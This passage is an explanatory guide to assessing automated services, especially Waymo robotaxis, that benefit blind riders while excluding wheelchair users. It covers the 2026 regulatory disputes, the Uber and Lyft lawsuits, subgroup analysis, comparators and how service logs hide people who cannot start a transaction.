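# Assessing AI deployments that help one group and exclude or harm another

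## How one automated service can help one group and shut out another

An automated service uses software or a machine to do work that a person used to do for the customer, such as driving a taxi, checking in a patient or carrying a meal to the door. Some disabled people gain a great deal from this. Blind people who have never driven can ride alone in a driverless taxi, which one rider in The Star's *Blind Waymo users revel in the joy of riding alone* (2026) describes as a "feeling of independence". But a person who travels seated in a wheelchair cannot get into the same car. Assessing such a service means finding out who gains, who loses and by how much, then deciding what to ask of the company that runs it.

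Three terms recur in that work. A subgroup is a part of the affected population that shares a feature relevant to how the service works for it. For example, using a wheelchair is relevant to a taxi service but hardly matters for a telephone line that takes spoken orders, where the clarity of the caller's speech matters a great deal. A deployment has split effects when it leaves one subgroup better off and another worse off or shut out. The comparator is what people would have had without the deployment, and "better off" and "worse off" are judged against it.

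Before driverless taxis arrived in San Francisco, ride-hail companies such as Uber and Lyft, which regulators call transportation network companies (TNCs), replaced the taxi dispatcher with an app and kept human drivers. *TNCs and Disabled Access* (2019), a study by the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), found that the companies had "revolutionized mobility" for blind users, who could now find their driver through the phone and pay without handling cash. Deaf people found work as drivers. Wheelchair users mostly could not use the service, and they also lost much of the taxi service they had before.

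### Four ways a group can lose

The most obvious harm is exclusion, where members of the group cannot use the service at all. For example, a blind patient cannot use a clinic's check-in kiosk if it has a touchscreen and no speech output. Operators have trouble seeing this exclusion because their records of failed transactions leave out people who could not start one. In San Francisco, SFMTA had no figures on how many people with each kind of disability used ride-hailing, or asked for a ride and did not get one.

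A service may also be open to everyone but work worse for some people. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examines software that predicts cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The software's sensitivity, the share of true cases it caught, ranged from 10% to 98% across subgroups that the researchers discovered in the data. Its accuracy, the share of all patients it classified correctly, varied much less, from 61% to 92%. Some of the variation in accuracy may come from how common the condition was in each subgroup, which ranged from 8% to 61% of patients.

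A service that works worse for one group creates a disparity, but the group suffers a loss only if it would have been better off without the service. A patient whose enlarged heart the software misses is worse off if a doctor working without the software would have caught it. If no doctor would have looked, even poor software may leave the patient slightly better off. Much argument about unfair systems confuses disparity with loss. A group may fairly object that a service helps it less than it helps others, but that is a different objection from saying that the service has made life worse.

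Sometimes the group loses an older service it relied on, as happened with San Francisco's ramp taxis, which wheelchair users can enter without leaving their chairs. Ride-hailing drew customers away from taxis. Ramp taxis cost more to buy, fuel and maintain than ordinary ones, so when income fell, some drivers gave them up and taxi companies cut back on the service. The city had issued 100 ramp taxi permits at the peak, but by 2019 SFMTA counted only about 40 ramp taxis in service. Monthly ramp taxi trips in the city's subsidised programme for disabled riders dropped to about 700 in the year after Uber launched its cheap UberX service, and SFMTA put the lasting decline at nearly a third. Wheelchair users still liked ramp taxis. In a 2017 survey, 95% of them were satisfied with their latest trip, and SFMTA concluded that they either could not hail a ramp taxi or faced a long wait.

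A study confined to ride-hailing would miss this loss, because wheelchair users had no ride-hail service before the companies came and very little afterwards. The study would need to compare their service with the taxis they would otherwise have had. The same is true in Washington, D.C., where taxis complete about 96% of wheelchair-accessible rides, according to NOTUS's *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?*. A new fleet there could harm wheelchair users by weakening the taxi trade, whether or not they ever try to use it.

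Finally, a service can harm people who don't use it. ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) reported that several delivery robots blocked a sidewalk in September 2026. A passer-by in a wheelchair has fewer ways around them than a runner does. Ride-hail cars had similar effects in San Francisco, where they accounted for roughly half of the change in congestion between 2010 and 2016. Congestion slows the buses that many disabled people ride. SFMTA also described conflicts at curb ramps, the slopes that let wheelchairs on and off the sidewalk.

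One group can suffer several of these losses at once, as San Francisco's wheelchair users did. The losses are still worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. A more accurate app doesn't help someone whose ramp taxi is no longer available, and adding ramp vehicles to a fleet doesn't clear the curb.

### Why an average misleads

Suppose that a new transport service reaches a town with 1,000 disabled residents, and that somebody counts the change in each resident's weekly trips.

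| Residents | Change in weekly trips per person | Total change in weekly trips |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | +2 | +1,200 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | −3 | −600 |
| All 1,000 | +0.6 (mean) | +600 |

The mean gain is 600 divided by 1,000, or 0.6 trips a week. That figure is correct, but it doesn't show that a fifth of the residents lost three trips each. The mean would be the same if 600 people gained one trip each and nobody lost any. It would stay above zero until the 200 residents who lost trips were each losing six a week. The median doesn't show the losses either, because the resident in the middle of the ranking gains two trips. If the evaluator surveys only the service's customers, who may well be the 600 residents who gained trips, the average gain rises to two.

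All 1,000 people in the example are disabled. An evaluator who reports results separately for disabled and non-disabled residents, as many guidelines recommend, will still report "+0.6" for disabled people as a whole. SFMTA wrote in its study that people with disabilities "are not a homogenous group".

Split effects correspond to what medical statisticians have long called qualitative interactions, where a treatment helps one subgroup and is useless or harmful in another. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* distinguishes these from quantitative interactions, where a treatment helps every subgroup but helps some more. Tamoxifen, for example, benefits patients with either of two types of early breast cancer, but benefits those with one type more.

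A trial of two blood-pressure drugs gives an example of a qualitative interaction. *Chlorthalidone vs Hydrochlorothiazide for Hypertension Treatment After Myocardial Infarction or Stroke* (Ishani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) analysed 13,523 US veterans aged 65 or over who had been randomly assigned to one drug or the other. The outcome was a major cardiovascular event or a death from any cause except cancer. The overall rate was about 10% on each drug, because a large benefit from chlorthalidone in one group offset a small apparent harm in the rest. Among the 1,455 patients with an earlier heart attack or stroke, about one in nine of the total, the rate was 14.3% on chlorthalidone and 19.4% on hydrochlorothiazide. Among the other 12,068, it was 9.9% on chlorthalidone and 8.9% on hydrochlorothiazide.

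The evidence that the subgroups differed is stronger than the evidence that the larger subgroup was harmed. The difference remained statistically significant after correction for the seven subgroup comparisons in the trial's plan, but the harm to the larger subgroup, taken alone, fell just short of significance. Ishani and colleagues had not expected the pattern and knew of no earlier study that described it. People who look for split effects will find some that are due to chance, particularly in small groups.

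Breaking results down by the usual categories may not be enough. *What Mean Impacts Miss* (Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes, 2006) studied Jobs First, a Connecticut welfare reform that the state tested by randomly assigning recipients to the new rules or the old ones. Because assignment was random, the results for people under the old rules give a good estimate of what would have happened to the others without the reform. A before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effects of the reform with those of the strong job market at the time.

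Jobs First let recipients keep their whole benefit while they earned anything up to the federal poverty line, and stopped the benefit after 21 months. This gave women without jobs a reason to work, and women earning a little above the line a reason to work less so that they would qualify. Consistent with these incentives, the reform had no effect at the bottom of the range of earnings, raised earnings in the middle and, before the time limit took effect, lowered them at the top. After the limit, it may have reduced income for a sizeable share of families. Researchers had usually looked for such differences by comparing average effects across groups defined by education, race or work history, but Bitler and colleagues found that the effects varied far more within these groups than between them. The effect on a woman depended on where her earnings stood in relation to the rule. For this reason,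 the definition of a subgroup above is based on how the service works for people rather than simply on census categories.

No choice of groups fully removes the difficulty of measuring how many people a service makes worse off. Let Y₁ be a person's weekly trips with the service and Y₀ the same person's weekly trips without it. The mean effect is the average of Y₁ − Y₀, which equals the average of Y₁ minus the average of Y₀, so an evaluator can estimate it from two separate sets of people, one with the service and one without. The share of people made worse off is the share for whom Y₁ is smaller than Y₀, which is 20% in the town above. The evaluator can't count these people directly, because that would require knowing both numbers for the same person, and nobody can be with and without the service at the same time.

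Suppose that half the people without the service make four trips a week and half make six, and that the same is true of the people with the service. These figures would fit a service that changed nothing. They would also fit one that left half the population worse off, because everyone who would have made six trips now makes four, while everyone who would have made four now makes six. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) makes the same point about subgroups, where comparing averages can reveal that effects differ but not which individuals the service harmed. Good subgroups narrow the uncertainty, and interviews with people who used the old service can narrow it further.

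### When both groups are disadvantaged

A common rule for judging a policy that helps some people and harms others is to give extra weight to whoever is worse off. The rule works well enough when a service saves prosperous commuters a few minutes but takes away poor pensioners' only bus. It gives much less guidance when a service helps blind people and harms wheelchair users, because neither group is clearly worse off.

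Two Washington residents who spoke to NOTUS show how hard it is to decide which group is worse off. Claire Stanley, an advocacy director at the American Council of the Blind, has had drivers pull up, see her guide dog and refuse to take her, and she welcomes driverless taxis. Kelly Mack, who orders wheelchair-accessible rides and expects most of them to cancel, asked the city's council to make driverless taxi operators provide accessible vehicles. Which of them is worse off depends on whether one counts refusals, hours of waiting, the cost of a trip or the number of alternatives, and people within each group differ widely on all of these. Even if people agreed on who was worse off, they would still have to decide how large a gain to one group could justify a given loss to the other.

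Public standards do not settle conflicts between groups that the same service affects differently. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Summary of standard CAN-ASC-6.2:2025* (2025) lists among its goals AI that gives disabled people equitable benefits, avoids unfair harm and leaves them the choice not to use it. A blind rider can appeal to the first of these goals and a wheelchair user to all three, but none gives one person's claim priority over the other's. Under Accessibility Standards Canada's *CAN-ASC-6.2:2025- Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), the committees that write the body's standards must take a "cross-disability perspective" to avoid creating new barriers by accident. This procedural safeguard helps people notice a conflict early but does not give them a way to resolve it.

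Accessibility researchers speak of "conflicting access needs". *Designing for Collective Access* (Tang and Piper, 2026) gives the example of a meeting where deaf participants may rely on visual cues that can distract some neurodivergent participants. Tang and Piper spent six months with a Californian water-sports organisation that had grown from a small team of blind and low-vision paddlers into a charity for people with many kinds of disability. The organisation had tried several communication tools, but none suited everybody. It ended up using Slack, WhatsApp and text messages side by side, which kept people involved but scattered its work across several places.

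Tang and Piper object to treating such conflicts only as problems to resolve. In their view, the word "conflict" draws attention to the differences between disabled people and away from the resources, rules and hierarchies that set them against each other. This objection has more force for taxis than for the visual cues, which help one person and hinder another in a way that better management would not wholly remove. A ramp does not make a taxi worse for a blind passenger, and the conflict there comes from which vehicles the company buys and who pays for them. Heidi Case, a wheelchair user and advocate in Washington, took much the same position when she told NOTUS that she supported other disabled people getting what they needed and wanted the requirements on operators widened. It therefore helps to check whether the groups' interests really conflict before asking whose should prevail.

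### The order of work

That question also explains the order of an assessment. The assessor first chooses the groups, what to compare the service with, and which outcome to count, because nobody can identify a group later if the data doesn't include it. The assessor then measures how well the service works for each group. If some group loses, the designers look for a way to remove the loss, since a different vehicle or a staffed desk may make a trade-off unnecessary. The assessor then checks the law, which may forbid an exclusion however large the benefit to others. For the losses that remain, the assessor estimates how much each group gains and loses, and only then do the people responsible for the decision weigh the gains against the losses. If they let the service go ahead, they set conditions and monitor whether the operator meets them. Assessments seldom follow this order exactly, since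 a complaint in the first month of operation may reveal a group that nobody had listed, and the assessor then has to go back and measure again.

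## Robotaxis: what blind riders gain and what wheelchair users lack

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, appeal to blind people mainly because there is no driver to turn them away. Waymo, the largest American operator, can therefore offer them rides without driver refusals, which years of rules and lawsuits have failed to get from human drivers. But its cars have no ramp, no space for an occupied wheelchair and nobody to fasten one down. In 2026, officials in California, Nevada and Washington, D.C., reached different conclusions about how much that should count against allowing more of the cars on the road.

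### How human drivers treat disabled passengers

In September 2025 the Justice Department sued Uber under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main federal law against disability discrimination. The department alleges that Uber and its drivers routinely refuse blind people with service dogs and people whose wheelchairs fold to fit in the trunk. It also accuses the company of charging passengers for cleaning up dog hair and charging cancellation fees for rides that drivers refused. The department is seeking $125 million for people who had complained.

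The Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* (2026) summarises the allegations that some drivers said a dog should wear a muzzle or travel in the trunk, and that others directed owners to Uber Pet, which costs more. The National Federation of the Blind's *United States Department of Justice Sues Uber for $125 Million* describes a veteran who uses a service dog for balance. After several refusals, he missed his flight and drove sixteen hours home in a rental car. The drive left him in bed for days, and Uber offered him a $15 credit.

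The Justice Department (2026) filed a similar suit against Lyft in November 2026, seeking $53 million. Maxwell (2026) noted in *Lyft Accused of Discriminating Against Disabled Passengers In New Federal Lawsuit* that some of the alleged refusals took place only the month before. Lyft rejects the allegations and says its policies already require drivers to take service animals and folding wheelchairs. Uber also disputes the case against it. In March 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the Uber case, but no court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

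Complaints alone cannot give a refusal rate, because that also requires the number of rides that went smoothly. The evidence that refusals are hard to stop is better. The National Federation of the Blind sued Uber over the same conduct in 2014, and in the 2016 settlement Uber agreed to remind drivers of their duty and drop those who knowingly refused a service animal. When the monitoring period ended in 2020, the Federation asked the court to extend it. The court declined because Uber was in "substantial compliance", though it found that discriminatory incidents had fallen "albeit only slightly". MPR News (2026) reported that Lyft agreed to pay $63,000 to a blind student in Minnesota after state investigators found that drivers had cancelled several of her rides between 2021 and 2023. Lyft disputes that it broke the law.

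A ban on refusals works only if a very large number of drivers obey it, or if the company finds out when they don't. A robotaxi has no driver who could refuse a passenger, but a blind passenger still has to find the car without a driver calling out. Waymo's app gives walking directions and lets the passenger sound the horn or play a melody from the car. It can also send the car round the block so that the passenger doesn't have to cross the street.

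People with folding wheelchairs gain less, because a robotaxi has no driver to refuse them but also none to lift the chair into the trunk. According to the National Council on Disability's *Ground Transportation for People with Mobility Disabilities 2025* (2025), a study by a federal advisory agency, the rear door opening of Waymo's Jaguar is small. A passenger travelling alone would have to pull the chair across their body and onto the seat. Older people who need an arm to the door also have no driver to help them. "Wheelchair users" is too broad a group for judging a robotaxi, because some can ride with help, a few can ride alone and others cannot get in at all.

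### Why the cars cannot carry an occupied wheelchair

Kelsey Brickl, a disability rights advocate, uses a 388-pound power wheelchair that does not fold, and she cannot move to a car seat. A vehicle that carries her needs a ramp, enough height inside, and a way to hold the chair still in a crash.

Headroom and ramps are harder to provide in electric cars. Firms that convert minivans for wheelchairs commonly lower the floor, which adds headroom and makes the ramp less steep. Electric cars usually carry their batteries in the floor, and Streetsblog reported that these bulky packs interfere with ramps. Brad Duerstock, a Purdue University engineer who led a prize-winning design for an accessible driverless vehicle, told the National Council on Disability that regulators should require at least 59 inches between floor and ceiling.

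Even with a ramp, somebody has to secure the wheelchair. The standard method uses four straps to fasten the chair to the vehicle, and the person in the chair cannot attach them. Some private vans instead have a docking station, a unit on the floor that locks onto a pin under the chair. But the installer fits each station to one owner's chair, whereas a taxi has to accept any chair. Duerstock's team built a dock that adjusted to the height of the pin, but it needed chairs with a compatible pin, which nobody manufactures. All the experts the council interviewed named this as an obstacle, and a coalition called SecureRide is now working on common standards.

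Two companies have come closer than Waymo to offering a wheelchair-accessible robotaxi. Cruise, then owned by General Motors (GM), demonstrated a working prototype in San Francisco in 2023, with a retractable ramp, more interior space and clamps for the wheelchair. The vehicle had no steering wheel, so GM needed an exemption from federal safety standards. That October, a different Cruise model dragged a pedestrian, and California suspended the company's permit. GM dropped the accessible vehicle in June 2024, citing a two-year wait for a federal decision and the legal limit on how many exempt vehicles it could sell.

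May Mobility, which runs small shuttle services, takes a less ambitious approach by fitting Toyota Sienna minivans with ramps. Three of the five vehicles in its service in Grand Rapids, Minnesota, were wheelchair-accessible. The vans steer themselves, but wheelchair users still depend on the onboard safety driver to fasten their chairs.

### Waymo's human-driven substitute

Waymo's fallback for people who cannot use its cars is a wheelchair-accessible vehicle (WAV) with a human driver, in which passengers can ride while seated in their wheelchairs. According to Waymo's help page *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles*, riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles can request a WAV in the app. In Phoenix, they phone Waymo's support staff, who order it for them. In Las Vegas, they get the phone numbers of three cab companies and make the call themselves.

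These arrangements require quite different things of passengers, and Waymo's help page gives no waiting times or fares for any of them. The available prices come from individual cases. *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb* (Girnus, 2026) describes Brickl's attempt to arrange a ride from the Las Vegas airport to her hotel. One private company quoted $373 each way, and another quoted $254 but accepted wheelchairs only up to 300 pounds. Brickl and her husband eventually switched to a different hotel, where a $1,000 "VIP arrival experience" included the transfer.

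One traveller's two quotes cannot establish the usual price, and neither came from the three cab companies that Waymo now lists. But any substitute service is limited by the local supply of ramp vans, which the National Council on Disability thinks is too small in most of the country. The council expects robotaxi companies' outside providers to repeat the problems of ride-hailing, where passengers who requested an accessible vehicle faced a long wait or a driver who never came.

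### The disputes of 2026

In Washington, D.C., a bill to allow robotaxis drew testimony from more than 80 people and organisations at a ten-hour hearing in July. The bill would have let companies run fleets of up to 200 vehicles without requiring any of them to be accessible. The law requires the city's taxi companies to make 20% of their fleets accessible, and taxis there completed more than 166,000 wheelchair-accessible rides in 2025.

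The bill's sponsor, Charles Allen, published a revised version in November. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) explained that it would have required operators to begin adding accessible driverless vehicles by January 2032, or 18 months after the city certified that one had entered commercial service elsewhere in the country, whichever came first. The accessible share would have had to reach 20% by 2034. A fund drawn from permit and mileage fees would have spent a quarter of its money on transport for disabled people for three years, then half. *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026) reported that Allen's own committee killed the bill on 12 November. This left blind residents still without robotaxis and wheelchair users without the accessible vehicles and fund that the bill had promised.

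Nevada's transport regulator, by contrast, approved up to 1,000 Waymo vehicles for one year on 21 August. Girnus reported that state law requires an operator with no accessible vehicle to refer the passenger to a provider that has one, but only if one is available. Brickl asked the regulator to halt the rollout until Waymo showed how it would serve people like her. The regulator replied that anyone who was not a party to the application could challenge the decision only in court. Brickl said her disabilities made emergency litigation in another state unrealistic. The regulator did say that Waymo must address accessibility before it receives the final permit.

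In March, the San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board's *Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego* (2026) urged the city to demand that wheelchair-accessible vehicles make up at least 10% of the fleet from launch, at all hours and with waits comparable to everyone else's. It also asked for audits, yearly reports of complaints and penalties for broken commitments. But the board can only advise the city, and California licenses robotaxis at the state level.

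In August, California Public Utilities Commission staff approved Waymo's expansion into more of the state in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The National Federation of the Blind of California, the LightHouse for the Blind and the Foundation Fighting Blindness supported the expansion. San Diego's transit agency and its taxi committee protested that the service would damage the taxi trade. Staff ruled that this was a general policy argument outside their review, which covered only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the existing rules. Those rules require safety measures to be accessible to disabled passengers, but they don't help wheelchair users who cannot board.

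### How the rules compare

| Rule | What it asks of operators | Position |
|---|---|---|
| D.C. taxi law | 20% of the fleet accessible, for companies with 20 or more vehicles | In force |
| D.C. robotaxi bill, as revised | Accessible driverless vehicles by 2032 at the latest, and 20% of the fleet by 2034 | Defeated in committee |
| Nevada law | Direct the passenger to an accessible alternative, if available | In force |
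| San Diego board's proposal | 10% of the fleet accessible at launch, with comparable waits | Recommendation only |
| California permit rules | A safety plan whose measures disabled passengers can use | In force |

Nevada's duty to refer is the easiest to meet, and a list of telephone numbers may satisfy it. The duty adds no vehicles, so an operator can comply even if the local cab companies have no van free.

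On paper, the proposed D.C. quota would have added enough accessible vehicles to matter. If the city had reached the revised bill's citywide cap of 800 robotaxis, 20% of them, or 160, would have been accessible. D.C. taxis now provide about 455 wheelchair-accessible trips a day. The 160 robotaxis could have matched that with fewer than three daily trips each, or just over four if a third were off the road for charging and cleaning. This estimate ignores where and when people travel.

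Owners of accessible vans do not always run them. Montgomery County, Maryland, next to D.C., authorised 100 licences for accessible taxis in 2015, but two years later the number of such taxis had not risen, because owners had not put vehicles into service. The county now reimburses up to $45,000 of the cost of a van if the van works at least 40 hours a week for 48 weeks a year over five years, and it pays $25 for each completed wheelchair trip. A small surcharge on ride-hail trips funds both payments. In 2013 the county had about 26 accessible taxis out of 850, and by January 2025 they were 40% of a fleet of fewer than 200. Their share rose about thirteenfold, but their number could at most have tripled because the total fleet shrank.

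A waiting-time rule, like the one the San Diego board proposed, comes closest to what passengers care about. The operator can meet it with its own vans or a contractor's, even while no driverless wheelchair-accessible vehicle exists. D.C.'s revised bill also aimed at equal waits, but it would have required the city's taxi regulator to close the gap across taxis, ride-hailing and robotaxis together. If the gap had persisted, it would have been harder to determine who was responsible.

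### Whether access should come first

People who want robotaxis on the road now can point to the suits against Uber and Lyft. The law already protects blind passengers, yet drivers still leave them at the curb. Supporters can also argue that keeping Waymo out of a city does not add a ramp to any other car, and that requiring a vehicle nobody sells would in practice ban robotaxis. Claire Stanley of the American Council of the Blind, who has never been able to drive, told NOTUS that in a driverless car "you feel that freedom and that autonomy".

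Some advocates also expect the companies to provide access without a mandate. Heuser (2024), in *Don't Keep Us Out of the Revolution!*, interviewed eight representatives of disability organisations and found that many of those who opposed regulation had worked well with the companies or thought that disabled customers would be profitable. Two of the blind organisations that backed Waymo in California belong to networks that have worked with it, since the National Federation of the Blind and the LightHouse helped recruit people to test its features. This gives them direct knowledge of the product and perhaps more confidence in the company than a wheelchair user would have. Ride-hailing gives reason to doubt that companies will provide access voluntarily, because evidence from litigation indicates that Uber and Lyft have mostly offered accessible vehicles only where local rules required them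 or somebody subsidised them.

People who want accessibility required from the start cite the same history. D.C. admitted Uber and Lyft over a decade ago without requiring accessible rides, which the director of its Department of For-Hire Vehicles now calls a "big flaw". Wheelchair users elsewhere sued for accessible service. The Congressional Research Service found three such cases that had gone to trial, and the companies won all three. The judges held that the plaintiffs had not shown a reasonable way to expand the service, and one blamed the shortage of drivers with accessible vehicles who wanted the work. The ADA does not require any company to buy accessible cars. If a council leaves the requirement out of the permit, wheelchair users have little chance of winning it later. Kelly Mack told the D.C. council that leaving it out was "putting the onus on my community to litigate".

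The National Council on Independent Living's *NCIL Welcomes Waymo to Washington, DC* takes a position between the two camps. The council, which represents people with all kinds of disabilities, celebrated the company's arrival and insisted that disabled people take part in the design "from day one", but it set no deadline for a ramp.

Waymo answers demands for a mandate by saying that it does not make vehicles and has found no electric one that is fully wheelchair-accessible and can also carry its equipment. The D.C. regulator called this "a little ironic". The city requires 20% of taxi companies' fleets to be wheelchair-accessible, even though, he said, these companies are tiny businesses in the same position as the multinationals and do not directly employ their drivers or own most of their cars.

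His reply answers the part of Waymo's argument about who builds the car, since cab firms also depend on manufacturers. A company that orders vehicles by the thousand has far more influence over a manufacturer than a cab firm does, and Cruise's prototype came from a partnership between such a company and a manufacturer. The prototype needed a federal exemption because it had no steering wheel, so its failure is poor evidence that regulators would block a ramp. May Mobility's Siennas are hybrids, which suggests Waymo's preference for an all-electric car is part of the difficulty.

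The reply is weaker on securing the chair, because a taxi driver does that by hand and a 20% rule for taxis assumes there is a driver. Nobody has shown a system that would let any wheelchair user board and secure the chair without help. An immediate quota of fully driverless WAVs would therefore be impossible to meet, and D.C.'s revised bill allowed for this with its 2032 deadline. But Waymo's argument does not apply to a quota that human-driven vans can satisfy, and Waymo told NOTUS that it was assessing how to provide such a fleet in D.C.

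### Worse off, or only left behind

A new service that wheelchair users cannot board leaves them behind, but it makes them worse off only if it weakens the services they use now. Brickl's main concern is this risk to existing services. She told Girnus that she does not object to driverless vehicles in general, only to "any fleet of vehicles that endangers existing access" for people in chairs like hers.

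Such a loss is most likely in taxi service, as the disappearance of San Francisco's ramp taxis suggests. American taxi ridership fell by about half between 2012 and 2017 as ride-hailing grew. In D.C., the number of active taxi drivers fell from about 5,000 in 2018 to 1,500 in 2023, although the pandemic must have caused some of that decline.

Chicago shows that the number of wheelchair-accessible taxis can grow even when the taxi trade shrinks. The city's fleet fell from 6,899 taxis in 2013 to about 3,600 in early 2017, but the number of accessible taxis grew more than fivefold between 2011 and 2021. The National Council on Disability attributes much of this growth to a city fund that collects fees from ride-hail companies and from taxis without ramps, and helps drivers buy, lease and maintain accessible ones. Accessible taxis provided 113,793 rides in the year to May 2024. Whether wheelchair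 users lose service when taxis decline seems to depend on who pays for accessible vehicles once income from ordinary fares falls.

By that reasoning, D.C. is better protected than it looks, because its remaining taxis already depend largely on government-subsidised fares. Waymo cannot take the wheelchair trips among them, but it could take subsidised passengers who can walk, including blind passengers, and a driver who loses those fares may stop running a van for wheelchair users. Las Vegas is more exposed, because Waymo refers wheelchair users there to cab companies while competing for those companies' other customers. If Waymo wins too many of them, wheelchair users may have no cab to call.

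Robotaxis might help paratransit, the door-to-door service that cities run for disabled people. In D.C., passengers must book it at least a day ahead, and Stanley says that shared trips can turn a 20-minute ride into an hour. If blind passengers moved to robotaxis, wheelchair users might find more paratransit places free, unless the city cut the budget to match. San Diego's transit agency raised a more immediate concern, telling the California commission that stalled Waymos could block its buses, trolleys and paratransit vans. It cited a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025.

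Ordinary public transport could lose passengers too. Streetsblog cites several studies in which about half of taxi and ride-hail trips replaced what it calls sustainable modes. These may include walking and cycling, so at most half of the trips replaced public transport, and the pattern may not hold for robotaxis. Some of Heuser's interviewees feared this loss of riders because many disabled people depend on public transport and would suffer if it lost funding.

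The evidence that robotaxis have made wheelchair users worse off is still indirect. It comes mostly from ride-hailing, which grew far larger than any robotaxi fleet has so far. Robotaxis may also take most of their customers from Uber and Lyft, which carry few occupied wheelchairs anyway. Brickl's hotel search suggests that Las Vegas has little accessible transport to lose, but it doesn't show that robotaxis reduced it, because she was already struggling to find a ride when Waymo had only just won approval. Finding out whether they do reduce it will take counts of accessible cab trips from before and after the fleet arrived.

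## Choosing the groups, the comparison and the outcome

A comparison of accessible cab trips before and after a robotaxi fleet arrives depends on choices the assessor makes beforehand. "Wheelchair users" may or may not include people whose chairs fold. The count may leave out people who gave up phoning for cabs years ago. "Before" could mean last year or the time before Uber. Each choice can make a loss look like a gain, so the assessor should make it openly and before seeing the results.

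### Diagnosis, ability or demographic category

Diagnosis is a poor guide to who can use a service, though clinics and benefits offices often group people by it because their records already contain it. For a study published in 2024, researchers interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities about delivery robots. Two had the same form of cerebral palsy, but one walked with two canes and the other used a manual wheelchair. Two others had spinal injuries at the same level of the neck, but one used a manual chair and the other a power chair. A driverless car without a ramp could carry the cane user but not the power chair.

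Grouping by ability works better because it starts from what customers must do to use the service. The assessor lists each step a customer must complete and the abilities it requires. A robotaxi customer, for example, has to order through an app, find the car, get onto the seat, stow any equipment and reach the door at the destination. The assessor then groups people by the requirements they cannot meet, such as seeing the car or moving to a car seat. These groups vary by service. An assessment of a kiosk would include people who cannot reach a button at chest height, but an assessment of a telephone line would not need that group.

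Ability depends on equipment, so it is useful to ask whether someone can do a task with the aids they normally use. Ability can also change from day to day. In a design workshop that followed the interviews, a cane user who could not bend down asked for a cargo robot that adjusted its height, partly because she might be using a wheelchair at the time. A record that permanently lists her as "walks with canes" would be wrong on some days.

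Age, sex, race and income are usually weak proxies for ability. "Over 75" includes people who use touchscreens easily and people who cannot see them. But demographic categories are appropriate when they are part of the cause of exclusion or harm, such as when drivers refuse passengers because of their race or when software has been trained on few speakers with a particular accent. One of the interviewees worried that a robot would misunderstand spoken commands for that reason. The company can also exclude people, whatever their abilities, through its choice of which neighbourhoods to serve.

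A service can pass tests with each single-impairment group and still exclude people with several impairments. For example, blind patients can listen to a kiosk with a screen and speech output, and deaf patients can read it. A deafblind patient can do neither, but separate tests with blind people and deaf people would not reveal the problem. When everyone must complete the same steps, a person who cannot complete one of them is excluded. A blind person in a power wheelchair may find a Waymo by the melody it plays but be unable to get in. Averaging her result with those of blind riders who benefit would obscure her exclusion.

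Six yes-or-no abilities produce 64 combinations, which is too many to test, and most of them describe few people or none. A more practical method is to list the ways to complete each step of the service and identify which combinations of impairments block all of them. This usually produces a short list of people to recruit.

### Learning who belongs without forcing disclosure

People have good reasons to keep a disability private, especially from a driver who might cancel. An operator can avoid most of this problem by asking what people need. A taxi company would learn more by asking whether a passenger needs a ramp than by asking what disease they have, and the question is less intrusive. The Washington Group on Disability Statistics, whose questions many national censuses use, similarly asks how much difficulty people have with seeing, hearing, walking, remembering, self-care and communicating,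 without asking for a diagnosis.

The operator should ask every customer the question, make answering optional and store the answers separately from customer accounts. The results should show customers who decline in a separate row, because they may differ from those who answer. Publishing a row for a rare combination of characteristics can identify someone, such as the only deafblind wheelchair user in a small town.

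A question asked inside an app doesn't reach people who cannot open the app. To find them, the assessor has to look outside the service, for example by paying volunteers from disability organisations to try it. These volunteers may be more confident with technology than other disabled people, so their results are more useful for locating barriers than for estimating how many people face them.

Another option is to use the robots' cameras. Each Coco Robotics delivery robot has five that record constantly, and software could identify wheelchairs in the video. Two people interviewed for the 2024 study wanted a robot to show that it had detected their wheelchair or slower pace. But storing these detections, rather than only using them to give way, would create a record of disabled people's movements that they never agreed to.

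### People who never appear in the log

Suppose that 100 people in a group need to use a clinic's check-in kiosk. Forty get past the first screen and 36 of those finish. The kiosk's log shows a success rate of 36 out of 40, or 90%. In the whole group, the rate is 36%. The two figures are connected by a simple product:

share of the group who succeed = share who can start × share of starters who succeed = 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36

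The log contains only the second factor. This can reverse a comparison between groups, and it can make an improvement look like a failure.

| | People in the group | Can start | Succeed | Success among users | Success in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, now | 100 | 40 | 36 | 90% | 36% |
| Group A, after a redesign | 100 | 70 | 57 | 81% | 57% |
| Group B | 100 | 90 | 72 | 80% | 72% |

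Group A looks better served than group B in the log, though only half as many of its members check in. The redesign lets 30 more people in group A start, and 21 of them finish. The newcomers find the kiosk harder than the original 40 did, so the success rate among users drops by nine points. A manager whose bonus depended on that rate would have a reason to reject the redesign.

The clinic can find the missing 60 people by comparing the log with its appointment list. A taxi or delivery company has no such list and must rely on surveys, census figures or the records of an older service. The estimate affects the success rate, which would be 30% in group A if the group had 120 members.

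The denominator should also exclude people who would not want the service even if it worked for them. Asking people directly whether they want it is unreliable, because those who have been turned away for years may say they don't need taxis. Asking which journeys or appointments they missed is safer.

### What to compare the service with

The clinic's figures also show why the choice of comparison matters. The kiosk serves 36 of the 100 people in group A. Let us say that receptionists checked in 94 of them before the kiosk arrived, and that the clinic could have spent the same money on a telephone line that 85 of them could use.

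| Comparator | People it serves | Apparent effect of the kiosk |
|---|---|---|
| The staffed desk, as before launch | 94 | −58 |
| The telephone line, the best available alternative | 85 | −49 |
| What remains once the desk has closed | 0 | +36 |

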